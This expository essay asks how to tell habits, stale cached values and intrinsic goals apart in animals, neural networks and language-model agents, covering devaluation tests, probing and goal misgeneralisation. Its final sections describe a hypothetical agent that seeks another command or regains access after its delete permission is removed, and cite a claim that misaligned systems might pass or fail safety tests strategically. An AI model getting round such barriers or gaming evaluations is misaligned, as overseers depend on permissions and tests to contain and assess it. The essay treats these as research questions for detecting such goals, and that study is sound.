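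Confidence can also be mistaken for value. A trained policy is usually most certain of its action where one action is much better than the rest, and those are often states of high value. *Latent Thinking Optimization* reports classifiers that detect reward signals in language models. Models answer easy problems correctly more often, so a classifier could similarly do well by recognising easy problems. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same problem would remove that advantage.

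In brains, Hayden and Niv add attention and the vigour of movement to the list. In *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013) separated value from motivation. They varied the size of the reward that rats could expect for a correct response and, independently, the threat of punishment for an error. A threat can make a rat try harder without making the reward larger. Some neurons tracked expected value and others tracked motivation.

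Hayden and Niv also propose a test based on arithmetic. If neurons encode value on a common scale, their response to two cues that each signal 0.1 ml of juice should resemble their response to one cue that signals 0.2 ml. There is no reason to expect this of neurons that encode the identity of each cue. The test would also work for networks, provided they were not trained on that combination of cues.

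Even a probe that detects only value may be detecting information that the network does not use. For example, if a policy once shared layers with a critic, a probe could still find the critic's information in those layers even if the policy's output does not depend on it.

### The dispute over action-value neurons

Neuroscientists have already argued about these problems at length. In the usual experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions whose chances of reward change from one block of trials to the next. Researchers fit a Q-learning model to its choices to estimate each action's value on each trial. They classify a neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing correlates significantly with exactly one of the two values. Several prominent studies found that 10–40% of neurons in the striatum met this criterion.

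In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) applied the same analysis to simulated neurons whose firing drifted at random, independently of the task. It classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, although slightly under 10% would be expected by chance. It also found action values from the simulated task in 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

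The false positives arise because learned values and firing rates both change slowly. They often rise or fall together by chance, and several hundred trials then contain far fewer independent observations than the statistical test assumes. Comparing each neuron with the action values from other sessions as well as its own helped, though repeating the blocks didn't. A genuine action-value neuron should fit its own session unusually well. In recordings from rats' basal ganglia, this requirement reduced the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. The stricter test also misses some genuine cases, but in simulations the share it detected fell much less, from 42% to 29%.

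A second error affects neurons that are involved in the choice. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an agent that learned by a policy gradient and never computed an action value. Its simulated neurons fired in proportion to its probability of choosing action 1, yet the standard analysis classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. That probability rises with the value of action 1 and falls with the value of action 2, so such a neuron should correlate with both. Because firing is noisy, often only one correlation was significant, and the analysis treated the other as absent.

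They propose to separate the possibilities with four pairs of reward probabilities, each signalled by its own cue and presented in random order.

| Cue | Reward chance, action 1 | Reward chance, action 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Across these cues, the sum and the difference are uncorrelated. A policy signal follows the difference, and a signal for the overall value of the situation follows the sum. The value of action 1 correlates with each at 0.71. A neuron therefore counts as an action-value neuron only if it correlates with both the sum and the difference. In simulations, 32% of true action-value neurons passed this test, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of drifting ones.

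In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied with a new analysis of their recordings from rats and monkeys. They argued that comparing sessions can be too strict, because sessions with similar schedules produce similar action values. They added three tests that create artificial data with the same slow drift. In simulations, all four tests produced about the expected 5% of false positives. With the three added tests, action-value signals in rats remained significant in every area examined except the dorsolateral striatum. Even with the comparison between sessions, the signals remained significant in several areas. Many neurons carried a mixture of action value, policy and the value of the whole situation.

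The exception is interesting because Manusky and colleagues made overtrained mice sensitive to devaluation by suppressing the same region, the dorsolateral striatum. A region that produces habits without holding action values would fit the repetition account. However, this analysis included only 123 neurons from the region, and the rats' chances of reward kept changing, so their choices were probably not overtrained habits.

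More recent recordings have not settled the dispute. Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, had mice turn a wheel left or right for a chance to have their dopamine neurons stimulated. Of 5,109 neurons in the striatum, 20.2% had activity that correlated significantly with the estimated action values, in a test that allowed for slow drift. But policy-gradient models fitted the mice's choices about as well as Q-learning did and made similar predictions from trial to trial. The stimulation evidently shaped activity in the striatum related to which action to choose, but the correlations alone cannot show whether that activity represents value.

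Networks are easier to test in some respects. An experimenter can freeze the weights, which removes drift from learning, and present situations in any order. But activity within a single episode still changes gradually, so a thousand steps from ten episodes are closer to ten independent observations than to a thousand. The experimenter should therefore test the probe on whole episodes left out of its training data, not just on individual steps.

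### When an intervention misleads

Altering the activity does not remove every ambiguity. For example, a layer might contain only two numbers, *v*, which tracks the value of pressing, and *p*, which tracks the tendency to press. The policy's logit gap is 4*p* and does not depend on *v*. If *v* and *p* were always equal in the data, a probe for value could not distinguish them, and the usual penalty on large weights would lead it to give each a weight of 0.5.

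When *v* and *p* are both 0.75, the gap is 3 and the network presses 95% of the time. Subtracting the probe's weights from the activity lowers *p* to 0.25, so the gap falls to 1 and the network presses 73% of the time. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network acts on the value *v*. If the probe were trained on data in which *v* and *p* vary independently, it would learn a weight of 1 for *v* and 0 for *p*, and the same intervention would leave the pressing unchanged. The probe's training data therefore matters as much as the intervention.

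Added vectors can also push a network into a pattern of activity that never occurs in normal use. An alternative is to substitute activity from another real situation. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried both approaches on a policy that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner.

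The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the location of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations, roughly a map of the maze. They replaced these channels' activations with activations from other mazes and checked the policy's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. That action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

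Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often made the policy head for the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better than changing that one activation or all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. If altering one representation doesn't change behaviour, the reason may therefore be only that the network has another copy of the same information.

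Mini and colleagues call these goal representations, and in one sense they are, since the policy uses them to reach a particular object. But a policy that had only learned to move towards cheese would also need to represent where the cheese is. Devaluation depends on whether the network also represents what the cheese is worth. Subtracting the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it made the policy less likely to seek the cheese, but often because it acted as if no cheese were there. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more. If the network represented worth, an experimenter should be able to make the cheese less attractive while the network still registers where it is.

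### Prediction errors in a language model

The clearest evidence of something like cached values in a language model comes from Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B a version of the two-step task in which every choice had a fixed result. The model played 100 runs of 30 rounds each, with random choices in the first seven rounds to help it explore. It often learned the best choices from the record in its context. The 8-billion-parameter model did no better than chance.

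Q-learning described the larger model's choices better than a rule that considered only immediate reward (2,729 versus 2,864, where lower is better). A repetition model scored 5,745, which is worse than chance. If the repetition model had been free to give repetition no weight, it could have matched chance on the choices it was fitted to, so the comparison probably used a rigid form of the repetition account. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model.

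They then searched the model's activity with sparse autoencoders, as Yao and colleagues did for repetition features. One feature, in the 34th of 80 blocks of layers, correlated at 0.58 with the reward prediction error of the fitted Q-learning model. Its activity jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the results of a choice partway through a run. Because this was the best match among the features of all 80 blocks, the correlation alone could overstate the resemblance, and the interventions are more convincing. Switching the feature off made the model earn less and choose less like a Q-learner, and forcing it to a negative value weakened the later features that tracked values and prediction errors.

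As a control, the researchers switched off the feature in the same block that correlated least with the prediction error, and the choices did not become less like Q-learning. But that feature may have little to do with the task. A stronger control would be to switch off a feature that is as active during the task as the prediction-error feature but tracks something else, such as the last choice.

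In one experiment, Llama was given the record of a Q-learning agent crossing a grid and predicted the agent's next moves. Its predictions were better when the record gave the true rewards than when the rewards were random, and switching off four features that tracked prediction errors made them worse. The values in this experiment belonged to the agent in the record, so a probe can find a value inside a language model that is not a value for the model's own actions.

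The other experiment had no rewards. Llama read a random walk between named points and predicted the next name. Its features resembled the successor representation (a correlation of up to 0.62) more than a table of how often each point followed another (0.49). Switching off the feature that best matched the corresponding prediction error reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Such features can help with prediction in general, so testing whether a signal is a reward prediction error requires changing the reward while keeping everything else the same.

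In the two-step task, Llama used something close to stored values to choose its own actions, which is evidence that a network trained to continue text can do more than repeat. But it built those values from the context, so they are not a habit acquired over long training.

### A protocol for one network

To find out why a particular network keeps pressing, an experimenter could train it on levers of 80 colours. Each colour would have one fixed reward for pressing the lever and another for leaving it alone. These two rewards would come in four combinations, chosen so that their sum and difference are independent. Half of the colours would give pellets and half sugar water, and half would appear three times as often as the rest. Crossing these factors gives 16 kinds of lever, with five colours of each.

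An input would signal when pellets or sugar water had become worthless. During training, the experimenter would turn this input on with four colours of each kind but never with the fifth. The devaluation test would then use the fifth colours on which the network normally presses. If the network stops pressing for the other four colours when the input is on but keeps pressing for the fifth, it can evidently read the input and change its behaviour, so the failure needs another explanation.

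Next, the experimenter would train probes on the 64 familiar colours and test them on the other 16, with a separate probe for each of five properties: the reward for pressing, the difference between the two rewards, the amount of practice, the kind of outcome and its present worth. A probe that had only memorised the colours would fail on the new ones. To see how well a probe could do by chance, the experimenter would repeatedly shuffle the properties among the colours and retrain it, much as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared sessions. A probe that reads the network's input directly would serve as another control.

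For each quantity that remains, the experimenter would alter the corresponding activity, measure the lever presses, and compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same size. Changing the encoded value of pellets should affect presses on every lever that delivers pellets and on none that delivers sugar water. If the network has memory, the experimenter would also probe for its position in the sequence of pressing and entering the tray. Replacing that position with one from another moment, while keeping the tray the same, would show whether the position or the tray determines the next action.

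| What the experimenter finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A quantity follows reward size when practice is equal, stays high after devaluation, and changes pressing when altered | Cached value |
| Tendencies follow practice when reward is equal, and no reward-scaled quantity affects pressing | Value-free repetition |
| Tendencies follow both practice and the difference in reward, but no quantity that affects pressing follows the sum | Response stamped in by reward |
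| The next action follows the position marker even when the tray shows something else | Action chunk |
| The outcome's present worth falls after devaluation, but altering it does not change pressing | The network has the relevant information and does not use it here |
| The outcome's present worth stays high after devaluation, and lowering it stops the pressing | The network plans with an outdated worth |
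| A value is readable, but altering it has no effect | No verdict, since the value may be unused or the network may hold another copy |

More than one account can apply to the same network. For example, a network might run a chunk because of the chunk's cached value. Changing that value should then change whether the sequence starts, and changing the position marker should change what happens after it has started.

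## What insensitivity to devaluation shows about an agent's goals

People who use a trained agent usually see only its behavior. If it keeps pressing the lever after the pellets have become worthless, they may conclude that pressing the lever, once a means of getting pellets, has become an intrinsic goal.

The same reasoning can be badly wrong when applied to people. Discover's *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?* describes someone who drives to work every morning, sets out one day for the shops on the other side of town, and ends up at work. The driver has not come to want to be at the office for its own sake. If the usual road had been closed, the driver would probably have remembered the shops instead of looking for another way to work.

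### What could keep the agent pressing

If the agent acts on a cached value, its estimate of what pressing is worth is out of date. It may seem to like pressing for its own sake, but experience of the worthless pellets would correct the estimate.

If the habit comes from value-free repetition, or is a response reinforced by reward, the lever press isn't directed at a goal. If the press is part of an action chunk, the agent may have an intact goal that it consults only between chunks.

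An agent with an intrinsic goal represents the pressed lever as an outcome, chooses actions because they bring it about, and values it whether or not pellets follow. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give reasons to expect that training can produce such goals. A step towards a reward often occurs more frequently than the reward itself, which makes the step easier to learn. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but left them caring more about food and love.

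### Whether the end has really lost its worth

An agent may also keep pressing because it still wants what the lever produces. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, give the example of rats that work for sucrose solution while hungry. Making the rats thirsty instead changes their behaviour only if they have previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, the switch does not change their desire for the solution, so a researcher who sees no change in behaviour would be wrong to conclude that the rats do not act on that desire.

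Weak devaluation causes similar errors. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes two experiments in which people pressed keys to earn red or yellow lemonade, and a cue associated with one lemonade made them work harder for it. The experimenters then made one lemonade taste bad. In one experiment, people had to drink what they had earned right after each block of the test, and the cue for the bad lemonade stopped having this effect. In the other, they could take the bottles away, and the effect disappeared in the first block but came back in the second. The lemonade tasted equally bad in both experiments, but its taste mattered less to people who did not have to drink it at once.

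Eder and Dignath also distinguish immediate outcomes from distant ones. A man who drinks a beer every evening after work may not care about its taste, but he may drink it to enjoy the evening, a goal he would still have if the beer were spoiled.

With a trained network, the experimenter can devalue the wrong thing in another way. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* suggests either setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, without telling the agent, or telling it that the outcome is worthless. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses, and Langosco and colleagues point out that a network trained to maximise it may instead learn to pursue something that accompanied it. A network that has learned to seek pellets may seek them just as much when they no longer earn reward, in which case pressing is still a means to an end.

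The experimenter should therefore offer the agent a free pellet next to something else it could take. Taking either one should require an unfamiliar movement, because an outcome can also trigger a practised response. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes rats that learned two actions in alternation, each for its own food. After the experimenters had extinguished both actions, a free delivery of the first food brought back the action that usually came next, even when the rats no longer wanted that food.

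### Criteria for acting on a goal

Heyes and Dickinson hold that an animal's action should be explained in terms of intentions only if experiments show that the animal believes the action causes an outcome and desires that outcome, and that the belief and desire together make the action rational. Experimenters can test the belief by changing what the action causes, and the desire by devaluing the outcome.

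An overtrained rat that keeps pressing after the pellets are devalued fails the test for pressing out of a desire for pellets, but this doesn't show that it desires to press. To test for that desire, an experimenter would have to repeat both tests with the pressed lever as the outcome, first changing which actions get the lever pressed and then changing how much the rat wants it pressed.

Heyes and Dickinson also worry that explanations by belief and desire are too hard to disprove. When an animal's behaviour no longer makes sense as a way of getting one thing, an observer can always suppose that the animal wants something else. The idea that a rat now likes pressing the lever is worth taking seriously only if it leads to predictions that could turn out to be false.

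Their record of one pigeon shows how such a prediction can fail. The pigeon pecked at a small visual stimulus that had reliably signalled food. Then each peck began to cancel the food. The pecking died away, so food followed the stimulus again, and the pecking returned. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials. If pecking had become an end in itself, losing the food would have given the pigeon no reason to stop. Getting food without pecking would have given it no reason to start again if it pecked in order to get food. A response triggered by a signal for food explains both changes.

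Some psychologists think habits depend on goals. Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, argue that habits respond to how valuable a goal is and how likely the action is to achieve it. In their view, people adjust habits slowly because they pay less attention to the consequences of routine behaviour. Wood, Mazar and Neal, in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, disagree, citing direct tests in which habits did not depend on implicit goals. De Houwer and colleagues, in *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, reply that this review dismissed goal-directed explanations too easily.

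Kruglanski and Szumowska's view gets some support from experiments in which pressing still delivers the devalued food. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, even extensively trained animals then cut back about as quickly as moderately trained ones. But if experimenters damage or inactivate the brain network for goal-directed control, animals tend to keep pressing for food they refuse to eat. The sensitivity to devaluation therefore seems to come from a goal-directed system that overrides the habit, rather than from the habit itself.

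The damaged animals also bear on the inference from persistence. When the system for pursuing goals is not working, an animal is more likely to work for food and then leave it uneaten, even though this behaviour seems to suggest that it enjoys the work.

### Blocking the usual route

Suppose the agent has always reached the lever through a short corridor. The experimenter closes the corridor but leaves open a longer route that first leads away from the lever. The agent has explored this route but has never used it to reach the lever. An agent that wants the lever pressed has a reason to take the longer route, but one that only responds to the sight of the lever or the corridor has no reason to walk away from both.

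The test needs two controls. In the first, the experimenter puts something the agent certainly wants at the far end of the detour, to check that the agent can find the way. In the second, the detour visibly leads somewhere else, and an agent that takes it anyway may only be wandering.

Taking the detour does not by itself show that the agent wants the lever pressed, because a planner with out-of-date information would take it too. In Dezfouli and Balleine's model, the planner values a chunk by a stored total, so it might look for a way back to the place where the chunk begins. Experiencing the worthless pellets should correct that total but should not end a desire for the pressed lever. For this test, the pellets should be worthless but not unpleasant, since even an agent that likes pressing might stop to avoid being ill.

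Suppose pressing is an intrinsic goal worth 0.4 to the agent. If the experimenter announces a penalty of 0.1 per press, the agent should keep pressing, but if the announced penalty is 0.6, it should stop before incurring any penalty. An agent with a habit ignores the announcement. Continuing to press regardless of the announced penalty is therefore better evidence of a habit than of a strong desire, as long as the agent responds to announced penalties for other actions.

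The experimenter can also put the lever in an unfamiliar room, where pressing it takes a different movement. In a new situation, habit strength starts at zero and there is no cached value. A network may still respond if the new room resembles the old one, so the room should look as different as possible.

| What drives the press | Usual route blocked | High price announced | Lever in an unfamiliar room | Worthless pellets experienced |
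|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | No new route | Presses until it has paid the price | Little pressing | Pressing fades |
| Value-free repetition | No new route | Keeps pressing | Little pressing | Keeps pressing unless something overrides it |
| Response stamped in by reward | No new route | Presses until learning from the cost weakens it | Little pressing | Keeps pressing if nothing else pays more |
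| Action chunk | May seek a way back to the start of the chunk | Planner weighs the price against the stored total | May run the chunk if it recognises the start | Stops once the stored total has fallen |
| Intrinsic goal | Finds a new route | Stops if the price exceeds the goal's worth | Finds a way to press | Keeps pressing |

The last column applies only to agents that can still learn, which excludes a frozen network without memory.

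### How much each result should change our minds

We can work out the strength of this evidence with Bayes' rule. We multiply the probability of each explanation by the chance of the observed result under that explanation, then divide by the sum of these products for all the explanations. The figures below are invented. We assume the tests are independent and group the habits by whether they involve a plan.

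Before any test, we assign a 5% probability to the agent having an intrinsic goal of pressing. An agent that knows the pellets are now worthless has a 5% chance of pressing anyway, and every other kind of agent has a 90% chance.

| Explanation | Before any test | After it keeps pressing | Chance of taking the detour | After it takes the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants pellets and knows they are worthless | 50% | 5.3% | 5% | 1.0% |
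| Habit with no plan behind it | 35% | 66.3% | 5% | 12.6% |
| Plan with an out-of-date worth | 10% | 18.9% | 80% | 57.6% |
| Intrinsic goal in pressing | 5% | 9.5% | 80% | 28.8% |

For the intrinsic goal, the first step is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The total for all four explanations is 0.475, so the new probability is 0.045/0.475, or 9.5%. This is almost double the original 5%, but only because persistence has nearly ruled out the agent that tracks the pellets' worth. The odds of an intrinsic goal against a habit that involves no plan are still one to seven after the test. Both explanations predict persistence equally well, so observing more of it would not help us choose between them.

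The detour multiplies those odds by 16 (0.8/0.05), which makes the intrinsic goal more than twice as likely as the unplanned habit. The out-of-date plan is now the main alternative. Suppose the agent then experiences the worthless pellets, the experimenter blocks the detour too, and the agent finds a third way to the lever. If the chance of finding a third way is 80% with an intrinsic goal, 10% with an out-of-date plan and 5% otherwise, the probability of an intrinsic goal rises from 29% to 78%.

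These conclusions depend on how unfamiliar the detour is. If an agent acting from habit would take the detour half the time, seeing it do so would multiply the odds by only 1.6.

If an agent keeps pressing but does not take the detour, the probability that it has an intrinsic goal falls from 9.5% to 2.6%, provided it took the detour when something it wanted lay at the end. This result is less reassuring when the agent is very capable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that a system with misaligned goals could behave well, or fail a safety-relevant test, when doing so served those goals.

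### Goals that trained agents appear to have

AI safety researchers usually encounter this problem as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what training rewarded. In Langosco and colleagues' best-known example, an agent plays CoinRun, a platform game in which reaching a coin earns 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

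They define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of a path τ that the agent takes while earning little reward. One treats it as an agent seeking some reward R, and the other as a device following a fixed policy d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or policy. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the first sum is larger on average. In a simple grid world, a policy that reliably went to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent under this method. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

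By this definition, a policy that only stored the right move for every square would also count as goal-directed, since it would reach the old location from anywhere. Heyes and Dickinson would also require a belief about what the moves cause, which such a policy doesn't need. The word "goal" in goal misgeneralisation therefore describes a pattern of competent behaviour, which a habit can sometimes produce.

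Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the CoinRun level passable. The critic gave its highest value to standing just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the policy went straight through all 114 times it got there. A stale value in the critic cannot explain this. Either a goal of getting as far right as possible or a stamped-in response of moving right would explain it. A level where the agent had to walk a long way left before it could get further right would help distinguish the two.

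In another game, an agent uses keys to open chests and earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys seems to have become a goal in itself. However, the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the corner display of keys it already held, which would not have given it any more. It may have had the goal of getting keys and mistaken the display for more of them, or training may have reinforced a tendency to approach anything that looks like a key.

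*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* offers more systematic evidence about persistence. The researchers trained 108 agents to find one or two objects in mazes, then had each agent choose between pairs of objects, using 100 mazes per pair. They used some of the choices to score each object. For 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents carried preferences from the first stage of training into unfamiliar situations and had to find a new way through each maze.

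That rules out a fixed sequence of movements, but not a habit of approaching certain shapes and colours. The agents had met a new maze in every training episode, so finding a way through one was well practised. A set of approach tendencies with different strengths would also produce consistent scores. More such observations would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same behaviour in the situations the agent was trained on. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the same difficulty in telling two goals apart. A network trained on labels that are always correct might learn to give the correct label or the label its human engineer would give, and its behaviour would differ only when the engineer would be wrong.

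Language models show a weaker tendency to pursue useless means. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the model gpt-oss-20B moved through a grid to a target square and sometimes needed a key to get through a locked door. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Taking that path added no steps, so even a slight bias towards the key could explain the result. Researchers could measure the strength of this bias by lengthening the path with the key one step at a time.

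Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, look more directly for intrinsification, in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. Each language model managed a simulated investment fund. In one version, its instructions set a lasting goal of low carbon emissions but told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. When the fund reached that size, more than 95% of the portfolio was in shares that suited the temporary goal. The model then had ten rounds to notice that the temporary phase was over, sell those shares and return to the lasting goal. All four models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted further from the lasting goal after a longer temporary phase, though by very different amounts. Newer models may behave differently.

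The effect of a longer phase resembles overtraining, and Arike and colleagues' follow-up experiments suggest a cause. Models became more inclined to continue patterns as the context grew, which fits a habit held in the context better than a new desire for profit. One of their two measures also counts shares that the model failed to sell, and a model can fail to sell shares without pursuing any goal. A new-route test would remove the usual tool for buying the profitable shares and leave an unfamiliar one that could also buy them. If the model confirmed that the temporary phase was over and then worked out how to use the unfamiliar tool, that would be much stronger evidence of intrinsification.

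A devaluation test on a language model must also account for the possibility that the model is continuing a familiar story about someone who cannot stop making money. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* recommends comparing the trained agent with a "told copy", the same model without the training but with a written account of it. If the told copy also keeps pursuing the devalued outcome, training may not be the cause of the agent's behavior.

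### Harm without a goal

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incompetent agent causes only accidents. A well-practised habit fits neither description, because it can produce competent behaviour in familiar conditions without aiming at a goal.

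Suppose an agent deletes old backups every night to save disk space. The company then buys more space than it can use, and the old backups become the only copies of important records. If the agent keeps deleting backups out of habit, the records are lost just as they would be if it wanted them gone. It may even do more damage than an agent that mildly prefers deleting, because that agent might stop when it learns how much the records matter.

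If an engineer removes access to the delete command, an agent that deletes backups out of habit can no longer delete them, though it may keep trying the command. An agent with the goal of deleting backups may look for another command or try to regain access. Barriers and permissions are therefore much better at containing habits than goals, and an agent that finds a way around a barrier calls for a stronger response than one that keeps trying the blocked command.

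The best remedy also depends on the cause. For people, *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* reports that changing someone's intentions does little to change a habit, and recommends disrupting the cues that trigger it and rewarding a new response. The equivalent for a trained agent is to change what it observes before it acts, or to train it on cases where the old action is no longer useful. If the cause is a stale value, the agent needs new experience or a new critic. If the agent's goal is intact but it doesn't consult that goal during a chunk of actions, it should observe and choose more often.

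Correcting a wrong goal requires training in which the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun error by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to give such rare levels more weight. Ordinary training maximises average reward, which a mistake in an unusual level barely lowers. Minimax training instead tries to make the largest expected regret as small as possible, where regret is the gap between the reward the agent earns and the most it could have earned. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find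 the minimax regret policy. The same approach should help against habits if the pellet is worthless in some training levels, because pressing the lever there would produce high regret.

Treating a wrong goal as a lack of skill could make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a separate model of reward. Improving the environment model makes the agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, the agent becomes better at pursuing the wrong thing. Similarly, more time to plan may stop an agent from pressing a lever out of habit, but if its goal is to have the lever pressed, the extra planning will help it find another way to do that.

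A developer who mistakes a habit for a goal can also pass that mistake on to the next agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines assistants that infer what people want from what they choose, and argues that common methods fail to separate what people want for itself from what they want as a means. In some environments, an agent trained on the resulting reward produces highly undesirable outcomes. A developer who watched an overtrained rat and inferred that it valued pressing the lever would make the same mistake, and would then reward the next agent for pressing the lever regardless of what the press produced.
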